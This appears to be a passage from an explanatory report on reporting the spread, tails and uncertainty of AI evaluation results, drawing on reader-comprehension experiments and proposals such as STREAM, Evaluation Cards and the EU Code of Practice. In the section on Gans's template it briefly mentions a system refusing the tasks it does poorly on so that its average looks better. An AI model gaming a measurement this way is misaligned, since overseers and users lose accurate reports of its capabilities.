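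Reporting the spread can mislead too, if a writer picks the extremes. If agents had the same 46% chance of success at 20 kinds of task, and testers tried 50 tasks of each kind, luck alone would typically put the best kind about 26 points above the worst. A writer could then report that AI is good at one and bad at the other. The 54-point gap between 79% and 25% is unlikely to be luck unless the samples were very small, but few readers could work that out, and a summary rarely gives the number of tasks.

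These are good reasons to keep summaries short, but not to leave out the spread. EconoTimes fitted the average, the trend, the 79% and the 25% into a two-minute article. TechRadar put the average and one of the extremes into a 26-word description, although it got the word "fail" wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* described the spread in AI use in one sentence. Experiments can test the separate question of whether readers take in the extra figures.

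A short summary also does less harm when readers can easily find the figures it leaves out. Someone who doubts a headline about OpenAI's 46% can follow a link to OpenAI's report and look for the rates by kind of task. For the AI Security Institute's 50%, readers have nowhere to look up which apprentice-level tasks the models failed, so the summary is nearly all the public will ever get.

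## Experiments on how readers understand spread

Writers who report the spread assume that readers will understand it. In experiments, people understand spread fairly well when a chart lets them count individual outcomes. They do much worse with confidence intervals, which seem to show the spread of outcomes but show only how precisely researchers know an average.

### The boulder game

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, asked people to imagine a contest against an equally skilled opponent, in which whoever slid a boulder farther across the ice would win 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. But the standard deviation of the slides (roughly, their typical distance from the mean) was 15.3 metres, so the special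 boulder would win only 57% of the time.

Everyone saw a chart based on the same 1,000 slides of each boulder, but the error bars differed. Some saw 95% confidence intervals, which extended about one metre either side of each mean. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of single slides and extended about 30 metres either side. The two boulders looked completely different with confidence intervals but almost the same with prediction intervals.

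The analysis covered 1,743 Americans. Those who saw confidence intervals thought on average that the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while those who saw prediction intervals said 67%. The gap was 1.29 times the standard deviation of people's answers (d = 1.29), a very large effect for a change of error bars. The confidence-interval group would also pay more for the boulder, 80 Ice Dollars compared with 50 (d = 0.57).

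Both groups offered too much, because an extra 7% chance of winning 250 Ice Dollars is worth only 17.5. Their main mistake was overestimating their chance of winning, since their offers were reasonable given what they believed. Someone who expects to win 86% of the time should pay up to 90, and someone who expects to win 67% of the time should pay up to about 43.

Readers can easily make the same mistake with AI leaderboards. Suppose one system passes 64% of 10,000 tasks and another passes 60%, each with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The first is almost certainly better on average. But if the two systems' results on each task are independent, the first passes and the second fails on only about 26% of tasks, and the reverse happens on about 22%. They get the same result on more than half. A minister who saw only the narrow margins might expect the first system to do better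 on nearly every task.

Adding a caption reduced the chart's influence but did not remove it. Some participants got a caption that described both the precision of the mean and the spread of single slides, whichever chart they saw. With the caption, the gap between the two groups' offers shrank from 30 Ice Dollars to 18, and the effect on the estimated chance of winning shrank from 1.29 to 0.40.

In a second experiment, with 1,830 people, Hofman and colleagues tried two more charts. One kept the confidence intervals but extended the axis to cover the range of individual slides. The other animated random slides of each boulder, one after another.

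| What the chart showed | Average offer for the special boulder |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 |
| Confidence intervals on a wider axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
| Animated single slides | 49 |
| (What the boulder was worth) | 17.5 |

The participants also placed 100 balls on a scale to show where they thought 100 slides would land. People who had seen confidence intervals drew distributions that were too narrow, with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, while the prediction-interval and animation groups drew slightly too wide a spread, about 17.5 metres. The confidence-interval group knew that slides varied but underestimated by how much. If they had read the bars as the spread of individual slides, their distributions would have had a standard deviation of about half a metre.

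All these questions were about single slides. Confidence intervals would have been the better chart for judging which boulder slides farther on average, and Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that an axis wide enough to show single outcomes can hide a small difference in means. A minister may need both kinds of answer, one about the average across the country and one about the single hospital or office where the system will work.

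Experts make this mistake too. Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty for *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023). Experts who saw only the precision of an estimate significantly overestimated how well treatments worked. Showing them both precision and spread made their judgements more accurate and, on average, didn't change their other impressions of the research. This suggests that people who write briefings can report both.

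Patients can make a related mistake. In *Exploring Cancer Survivor Needs and Preferences for Communicating Personalized Cancer Statistics*, a 57-year-old breast cancer survivor wanted to see the range around a five-year survival rate of 44%, explaining that with a wide range a patient might "still be on the positive side". But a wide confidence interval usually means that researchers had data on few patients, not that more of them lived a long time. Gould found grounds for hope in the spread of survival times, which a confidence interval doesn't measure.

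### Building and reading a quantile dotplot

A quantile dotplot draws a distribution as a small number of dots, each of which stands for an equal share of the outcomes. A plot with ten dots divides the outcomes, ordered from lowest to highest, into ten equal shares and puts a dot at the middle of each, at the 5th percentile, the 15th and so on up to the 95th. Dots that would overlap go on top of one another, so the stacks are tallest where outcomes are most common.

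Take a group of patients with a constant risk of death and a median survival of 12 months. The formula behind the oncologists' multiples gives these positions:

| Percentile | 5th | 15th | 25th | 35th | 45th | 55th | 65th | 75th | 85th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 24 | 33 | 52 |

A patient who wants to know the chance of living at least 30 months counts the dots to the right of 30. There are two out of ten, so the chance is about 20% (the exact figure is 18%). Readers can also start from the risk they are willing to take. The *Quantile Dot Plot Example* for the graphics software Vega shows possible arrival times for a bus as 20 dots. Someone willing to miss two buses in 20 counts two dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time shown at the second dot.

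Choosing ten patients at evenly spaced percentiles gives the same chart every time. Drawing them at random would be simpler, but the chart would then depend on luck, and about 35% of such charts (0.9¹⁰) would include nobody from the longest-surviving tenth.

The more familiar way to draw a distribution is a density curve, where the area under the curve over a range of values is the chance of landing in that range. People are bad at judging areas. *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a blog post by a researcher who works on these charts, explains that dots replace that judgement with an easier one.

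Dots don't help with very rare outcomes. In a chart of 20 dots, the last dot stands for the top 5% of cases, so a failure that happens once in a thousand uses would not show up.

### Estimating when a bus will arrive

In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed these dotplots for a phone app that predicts bus arrivals. They tested them on 541 people, 90% of whom already used the app. Each person saw four kinds of chart, one in each of four everyday situations, such as deciding whether there was time to buy a coffee. Participants used a slider to estimate chances, such as the chance that the bus would come within ten minutes.

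People's estimates were slightly too high on average with every chart, so the charts differed mainly in how much the estimates scattered. When the true chance was 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots and 13 with a density curve. Kay and colleagues describe the 20-dot chart as about 1.15 times more precise. A chart with 100 dots was no better than the curve, probably because people don't want to count that many. With 20 dots, the stacks rarely had more than five dots, a number most people can recognise at a glance.

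That is a modest gain, but the 20-dot chart had another advantage. People who were more confident in their answers tended to be more accurate, though the link was weak. No other chart showed this link. However, participants rated the density curve 66 out of 100 for looks and the 20-dot chart 43, which might matter to newspaper picture editors.

One finding came from the design work rather than the experiment. An early version showed the predicted arrival time at the edge of the screen, away from the chart, so users could read the time and ignore the uncertainty. Kay and colleagues moved the time onto the distribution so that anyone who looked at one would see the other. An AI briefing with the average in the headline and the spread in an annex has the same fault as the early design, because readers can take in the average and ignore the spread.

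### Forty decisions in a row

People who estimate a chance correctly may still make a bad decision. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) therefore had 408 people decide when to leave for a bus, up to 40 times each. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for every minute at home watching television and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute at the bus stop. After each decision they learned whether they had caught the bus, and the coins counted towards their pay.

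By the end of the experiment, people with 50-dot plots made decisions worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). Their results also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, 4 points lower than without any uncertainty information.

A survival curve, a kind of chart Gould would have recognised, did nearly as well. It showed, for each moment, the chance that the bus had not yet come. Fernandes and colleagues found that these curves led to better decisions than density curves, although earlier research had suggested that the public would find survival curves confusing.

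Some people saw only a sentence giving a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would arrive at a stated time or later. The 60% and 99% versions worked almost as well as the 20-dot plot, but the 85% version was hardly better than no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues think the sentences fell short because a single cut-off can't suit every decision.

Decisions with the best charts also improved with practice, by about 5 percentage points over the 40 rounds, while decisions based on a single predicted time hardly improved. Most of the dotplot's final lead must therefore have come from learning, so someone who sees such a chart only once should benefit less.

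Showing readers more information about uncertainty doesn't always help them. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) reports that explicitly showing a sample's predictive uncertainty didn't measurably improve the conclusions people drew from scatterplots. One possible reason is that participants had trouble reading the intervals.

### Counts of people instead of percentages

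Medicine has used the same idea for longer. Kay and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that more medical experts could work out what a positive test result meant when given counts of people instead of probabilities. A review of visual aids found that icon arrays, grids with one figure for each patient who lived or died, helped people assess risk more accurately.

An invented AI example shows why counts help. Suppose one user in 1,000 is trying to misuse a system, and a detector catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of 100,000 users, 100 are misusers, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent users. So only 90 of the 1,089 flagged users, about 8%, are misusers. Many people given the percentages would guess about 90%. The counts give the same information but make it easier to see how many innocent users there are.

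Designers of icon arrays have tried scattering the affected figures around the grid instead of grouping them, to suggest that people are affected at random. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, reports that such methods had no significant effect on how people perceived the risk. There was too little evidence to tell whether they helped patients understand the randomness.

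### Whether ranges reduce trust

Officials and journalists may worry that a range makes them look unsure of their facts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 4,249 people in four online experiments. In the first, participants read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

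On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the single figure, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Across all four experiments, the range reduced this trust only slightly (d = −0.15), while the sentence reduced it much more (d = −0.55). The range barely affected trust in the people behind the number. Participants' opinions on immigration didn't change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, which suggests that ranges are safe to use on divisive subjects too.

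The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those whose article gave the rate as 3.9% ("between 3.7% and 4.1%") noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which reports a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries and another of 2,309 people in the UK. Results were similar for current figures and forecasts. Telling people that a number was uncertain without saying by how much could reduce their trust in both the number and its source.

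These small average effects could hide a spread among readers, with some trusting a ministry more for giving a range and others trusting it less. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier American research in which between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

The ranges in these experiments also showed uncertainty about a single fact, such as how many people were out of work. With the spread of an AI system's results, testers can be certain that the system scored 79% on one kind of task and 25% on another. The experiments on trust didn't test this kind of spread, but reporting it should damage trust no more than reporting the range around an estimate, and perhaps less, because the testers aren't admitting ignorance.

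### Words for probabilities

Readers also differ considerably in how they interpret probability words such as "likely" and "unlikely", according to a large body of research noted by van der Bles and colleagues. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tries to prevent this by defining its terms, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, but this helps only readers who know the definition. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review, recommends printing numbers alongside the words, which can make interpretations more consistent.

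In the third of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" considered the figure no more uncertain than did people who read the number alone. So adding "estimated" to an AI success rate is unlikely to make readers see the rate as uncertain.

### From buses to AI systems

These experiments were about boulders, buses and public statistics, so how much they apply to AI depends on why each format worked. Counting dots, for example, requires no knowledge of buses. Fernandes and colleagues expect their results to apply to other decisions where people have to judge chances and no single cut-off suits everyone. Decisions about using AI fit that description, because a programmer who checks every answer can tolerate many more failures than a company that checks none.

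Unfamiliar units are a bigger obstacle. Readers know what it means to miss a bus, but many misread METR's time horizon. A well-drawn distribution of horizons would still show them the spread of a quantity they had misunderstood. Even for a familiar measure like unemployment, van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of the range had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. They suggest that readers without context couldn't tell a wide range from a narrow one.

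Bus passengers also find out within minutes whether they left too late, and participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study got this feedback up to 40 times. A minister may decide only once whether a government department should adopt an AI system, and the results may take years to appear.

Another difference is that a passenger can't know which mornings the bus will come early, so the dots show nearly everything worth knowing. Many AI failures are more predictable. The invented system Fixed, which always solves the same six tasks out of ten, would get six dots for success and four for failure, but its users would learn much more from a list of the four tasks it fails.

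Some readers may not want to see the spread. Five of Kay and colleagues' participants worried that if they were shown the full uncertainty, missing a bus would be their own fault. One preferred a single arrival time because then "you missed the bus and can just blame the app". An official who has to defend a decision about AI could easily prefer a single score for the same reason.

Researchers could test much of this directly and cheaply. They could show some officials only OpenAI's 46% success rate and show others the 79% and 25% as well. They could then ask both groups how much they think success varies between kinds of work, and whether they would give the agents a particular job. They would need about 100 officials per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, the size that remained in the boulder game when people had the full caption. They would need about 700 per group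 for the same chance of detecting a loss of trust as small as the 0.15 in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments.

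## Proposals for reporting distributions and tails

Several recent proposals would have AI developers publish more than an average, so that readers can see how results are spread. The proposals differ in which figures they would add, and the right choice depends on the reader. A person with one task to give an AI, a minister planning for a whole country and a regulator setting a safety limit need different figures from the same test.

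### One result, three readers

Suppose a government benefits office tests an AI system on 1,000 tasks, 100 of each of ten kinds:

| Kind of task | Completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Translating letters | 95% |
| Summarising reports | 92% |
| Scheduling appointments | 90% |
| Answering routine questions | 88% |
| Drafting letters | 85% |
| Checking forms | 80% |
| Updating records | 75% |
| Calculating payments | 60% |
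| Assessing complaints | 40% |
| Deciding appeals | 15% |

The average is 72%. In 4 of the 1,000 tasks, the system also changed the wrong person's payment.

The average is of little use to a caseworker deciding whether to hand over a particular task, who needs the figure for that kind of task, such as 15% for appeals or 95% for translating letters. The minister wants to know how many of the office's million tasks a year the system could complete, which requires a mean weighted by the office's own mix of work. If the ten kinds of task are equally common, the answer is 720,000. If complaints and appeals make up half the work and the other eight kinds share the rest equally, it is about 553,000.

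The regulator has to decide whether wrong payments are rare enough. Four in 1,000 would mean 4,000 a year, but four cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,100 to 10,200 a year, so a regulator with a limit of 2,000 couldn't tell from this test whether the system was within it.

The office could announce the result as an average, as worst, typical and best cases like the oncologists', or as a statement about the tail. Each would probably lead the three readers to different beliefs:

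| Announcement | Caseworker with an appeal | Minister | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI completes 72% of benefits tasks." | Expects success, though the system fails 85% of appeals | Expects 720,000 tasks a year, which is right only if the mix of work matches the test | Learns nothing about wrong payments |
| "The AI completes 15% of its worst kind of task, 60% to 90% of most kinds and 95% of its best." | Knows to ask where appeals come in the list | Can't work out a total | May take 15% for the worst case, though an unfinished appeal can do less harm than a wrong payment |
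| "The AI changed the wrong person's payment in 4 of 1,000 tests." | May think it does everything else well | May cancel the project without knowing its benefits | Has the right figure, but still needs the yearly number of tasks |

A list of completion rates by kind of task is more useful than the range, because a caseworker can see that a task is an appeal, whereas a patient can't know which tenth of the survival curve he belongs to. When there is no room for the list, one sentence can still give each reader a relevant figure: "The system completed 72% of tasks, from 15% of appeals to 95% of translations, and changed the wrong person's payment in 4 of 1,000."

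### STREAM and the best run

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. Three of the criteria concern the model's results:

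| Criterion | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | The most suitable ones, such as the mean, the maximum or both | Also a reason for choosing them, with the figures in text, a table or a labelled graph |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, standard error or similar measure | Also the number of runs, with the figures presented as above |
| Other test conditions | Results from important variations, such as weaker safeguards, or a statement that there were none | Summary statistics for the variations, or a reason for not testing any |

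A plot of the full distribution is "encouraged, but not necessary", so a developer could earn full points for its statistics with a well-explained mean and a confidence interval, neither of which shows the spread. Reporting only these is risky in a briefing for non-specialists, because in the boulder experiments, confidence intervals made people far too sure of the outcome of a single slide.

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter even when the typical one is harmless. In one of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, but scores 68.8% on its best run. A reader who saw only the interval would not expect a score that high. In another invented example, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that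 a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. If both examples described the same test, the model's mean score would fall below that threshold, but its best run would exceed it.

But a maximum, such as the best score in an uplift trial, rises with the number of tries. The invented model's scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If they follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 60% on average, and the best of a hundred about 68%. A developer that tests more thoroughly will therefore seem to have a more dangerous model. Readers can't interpret a maximum without the number of runs, so that number ought to be part of the minimum to report. Reporting a percentile chosen in advance would avoid most of the problem here too.

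McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade the reporting, not the test, so a developer could earn full points for a thorough account of a bad test. This version covers only benchmarks, and they warn that it isn't sufficient for uplift studies.

### The jagged-intelligence template

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, went further towards reporting the spread. Gans, an economist, suggested a template with four parts, which the benefits office could fill in like this:

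| Part of the template | Benefits office |
|---|---|
| Mean score | 72% |
| At least one measure of dispersion or of the worst areas | 15% on appeals, the worst tenth of the kinds |
| Scores reweighted for particular uses | 55% for an office where half the work is complaints and appeals |
| A separate test of rare, serious failures | 4 wrong payments in 1,000 tasks |

This comes close to serving all three readers. For the second part, Gans would also accept the coefficient of variation of the error rates, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. For the benefits office it is 0.89, which few ministers would know how to interpret. Results for the worst areas are easier to understand. For MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Gans suggests publishing results for the worst tenth of subjects, or about six.

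Gans also thinks developers should report how much of the work a system does. Otherwise a system could look good by refusing the tasks it is bad at. If the benefits office's system refused to handle complaints and appeals, its average on the remaining tasks would be 83%, even though it had not improved at any task.

The theory behind the template is that ordinary benchmarks make AI look more reliable than users will find it. Gans compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, with long spans standing for topics the system knows little about. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In general,

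average span under a walker = average span × (1 + CV²)

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the spans. Here it is 0.6, and 5 × 1.36 is 6.8. A benchmark that tests every topic equally is like an engineer who averages the spans, while users are like the walker.

The arithmetic is right, but it describes AI only if users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge. People may mostly ask about common subjects, which a system has learned best, and the benchmark average would then be too pessimistic. Reweighting the scores by actual use would correct the error in either direction, so the template doesn't depend on the bridge analogy, though it does require companies to publish what people use their systems for.

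Gans makes a stronger argument about stakes. Suppose one system's errors are of size 0 or 8, equally often, while another's are always of size 5. The first has the smaller average error, 4 compared with 5, but the larger average squared error, 32 compared with 25. The first is therefore better if harm is proportional to the size of an error, but the second is better if harm grows with the square of the size, as it might when a large mistake sets off others. Two buyers can be right to rank the systems differently, so a single ranking can't serve both.

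### Evaluation Cards and what is missing now

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) addressed the more basic problem that companies, leaderboards and researchers publish results in different forms. They built a public tool that gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and points out missing information. The tool's default view is for policymakers and other non-specialists, and replaces technical warnings with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The policy people they interviewed had asked for clear takeaways because they have little time to piece the technical details together.

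The tool rates whether someone could rerun a test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. None of these ratings shows how unevenly a system performs across tasks. But a reader can go from a benchmark score to the scores for its parts, such as algebra within a mathematics test, wherever someone has published them. That could be more useful to the caseworker with an appeal than any measure of spread.

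The comparability warning has a weakness: it appears when two reports of the same result differ by more than 5%, regardless of how much they could differ by chance. The invented system Variable, for example, has a 60% chance of success on every task. On a test with 100 questions, two of its runs would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time, even with no error in either report. With 10,000 questions, a three-point gap would almost certainly be real but would trigger no warning.

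Ghosh and colleagues also used the tool to audit public reporting. For 96.5% of the results they examined, at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was missing for 93.9%. Among the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported on, outsiders gave 16.6% of the settings on average and developers gave none. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second score to compare it with.

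These figures measure documentation rather than spread, and the tool may miss details that a developer published only in a long system card. The audit found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. However, the project had matching descriptive records for only a third of its 635 benchmarks, so the low figure probably reflects gaps in its own database as well as in the original reports.

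System cards vary in how fully they report results. McCaslin and colleagues, citing earlier reviews, write that many companies frequently omit key quantitative details. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gave both the average and the best result for its virus-protocol trial, as STREAM recommends for a benchmark. For its staff survey, the same card gave only a geometric mean and described the distribution as "wide".

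### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce any systemic (large-scale) risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out a detailed way to comply (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). The Commission notes that this part of the Code matters only to a few companies. Following it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company that does so is complying with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

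Under the Code, a company has to publish a summary of its results and safeguards only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The company doesn't have to publish an average or a distribution.

The EU's AI Office, which oversees these companies, gets much more. A company must send it all the relevant evaluation results, an explanation of the scoring, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model at its full capability. It must also send at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random samples protect well against hand-picked examples, but five are too few to reveal the tail. If 1% of outputs are dangerous, five samples have only a 5% chance of including one, and the Office would need about 300 for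 a 95% chance. The Code partly makes up for this by letting the Office request more samples and requiring companies to include any particular run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

The Code also requires companies to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate". The Code doesn't require a company to report the spread of its results to anyone, though the AI Office may be able to calculate it from the full results it receives.

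California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law is therefore about the tail, but it doesn't prescribe any statistic for describing it, so a developer could meet the summary requirement with a paragraph of prose.

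### The case for reform, premise by premise

People who want developers to publish distributions and tails usually rely on five premises, and each could turn out to be false:

| Premise | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Readers take the central figure for the case they should expect | Evidence that officials already allow for wide variation |
| The spread is large enough to change decisions | Results that hardly vary, or decisions that depend only on the total |
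| Testers can measure the spread | Too few tasks or runs, or too many flawed tasks |
| Readers who see the spread form truer beliefs | Experiments in which it leaves officials no better informed, or worse |
| The spread survives retelling | Headlines and briefings that keep dropping it |

Good evidence shows that people misread averages and medians, but it comes from cancer patients and participants in online experiments. Ministers have advisers, some of whom probably know that an average hides variation. But this general knowledge wouldn't tell them that a particular system fails at appeals, so even a sceptical minister would gain something from the extra figures.

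The size of the spread is the best-supported part of the case. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at one kind of research work and 25% at another, and almost anyone deciding what to delegate would want to know that. The spread matters less to someone who needs only a total, like the minister in the benefits example, as long as the average reflects the right mix of tasks.

Testers can compare results across kinds of task with far fewer tests than they need to measure very rare failures. In the invented office, comparing ten kinds of task took 1,000 tests, but ruling out failures more common than one in a million would take millions. Developers could therefore publish results by kind of task now, often from data they already have, while figures for the far tail will mostly have to be forecasts or upper bounds.

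Whether readers would form truer beliefs is much less certain. Seeing the spread improved people's estimates in the boulder game, but hearing the best and worst cases made no significant difference to what viewers of the filmed cancer consultation believed. If officials responded to AI results as those viewers did, publishing the spread would do little to improve their beliefs directly. The people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed made mostly positive comments about their tool, but people can like a format without understanding it, and Ghosh and colleagues still plan a systematic study of the tool's usability.

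Developers partly control how their results are retold. Some coverage of OpenAI's agents kept the spread even though OpenAI's one-sentence description gave no figures for it. A journalist in a hurry is more likely to repeat two numbers if the developer has put them in the same sentence. Even if every headline dropped the spread, regulators and companies that read the original would still benefit from having it.

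Most of these premises could therefore be partly false without defeating the case. Failing to improve readers' beliefs would be more serious, because developers would then be publishing figures that didn't inform most readers and could mislead some in new ways.

### Selective quotation

When a company publishes several figures instead of one, people can choose which to quote. In McCaslin and colleagues' example of good reporting, an invented model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. With extra software, a larger computing allowance and the best of five answers, it averages 63.7%, and its best run reaches 81.9%. The company's press office could truthfully quote 47%, and a critic could truthfully quote 82%.

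But without rules, the company can choose that one number after seeing the results. The usual remedy is for developers to decide before testing which statistics to report, under which conditions, and which results would change their conclusions, then file the plan with someone independent. STREAM encourages this but doesn't require it. To earn the full point, a developer only has to state whether it registered its interpretation beforehand, even if the answer is no. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a registered plan, but the field was empty for every benchmark in the audit, though the tool is too new for this to prove much.

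Journalists and critics can still quote whichever line they like from a fixed format, but the format makes omissions easier to notice. If every system card gave the same four figures in the same order, a reader who saw only one figure would know which others to look for. The format would need occasional revision, since a rule that works for today's systems may fail for later ones, as the oncologists' multiples did for immunotherapy. STREAM allows developers to change a registered interpretation if they disclose the change.

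### Vivid failures

A worst case can mislead as badly as an average. "AI changes the wrong person's payment" is more newsworthy than "AI completes 72% of tasks", and people who read only that headline might think it happens every day in every office. Giving the rate, 4 in 1,000, helps, as does comparing it with the rate for people. If the office's staff make the same mistake in 20 of every 1,000 tasks, the system is clearly safer, even at the top of its confidence interval. If staff make it in 6 of every 1,000, the test is too small to show which is safer. STREAM requires developers to give a human comparison or explain why there isn't one, and that comparison matters even more in a headline about a failure than in a table of scores.

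Some rare failures would be so harmful that it hardly matters how often people cause the same harm. A regulator can't accept a biological attack just because people have also carried out such attacks. For failures like these, the worst case deserves prominence, but readers should still learn how many attempts it took to produce and whether it happened in a test or in real use.

### Results too dangerous to publish

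Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. A full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons knowledge could teach someone how to make such a weapon, and a table of results by kind of attack could show criminals where a model's safeguards are weakest. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

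Even then, much of the spread can stay public. One of McCaslin and colleagues' examples blacks out the pathogen's name and every step of the procedure but still shows that the question was at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A developer could likewise publish how often attacks succeeded in the worst tenth of scenarios without describing the scenarios. Readers would have to trust the independent body about the rest, which is reasonable only if that body has seen the full results and is free to say that the public summary is misleading.
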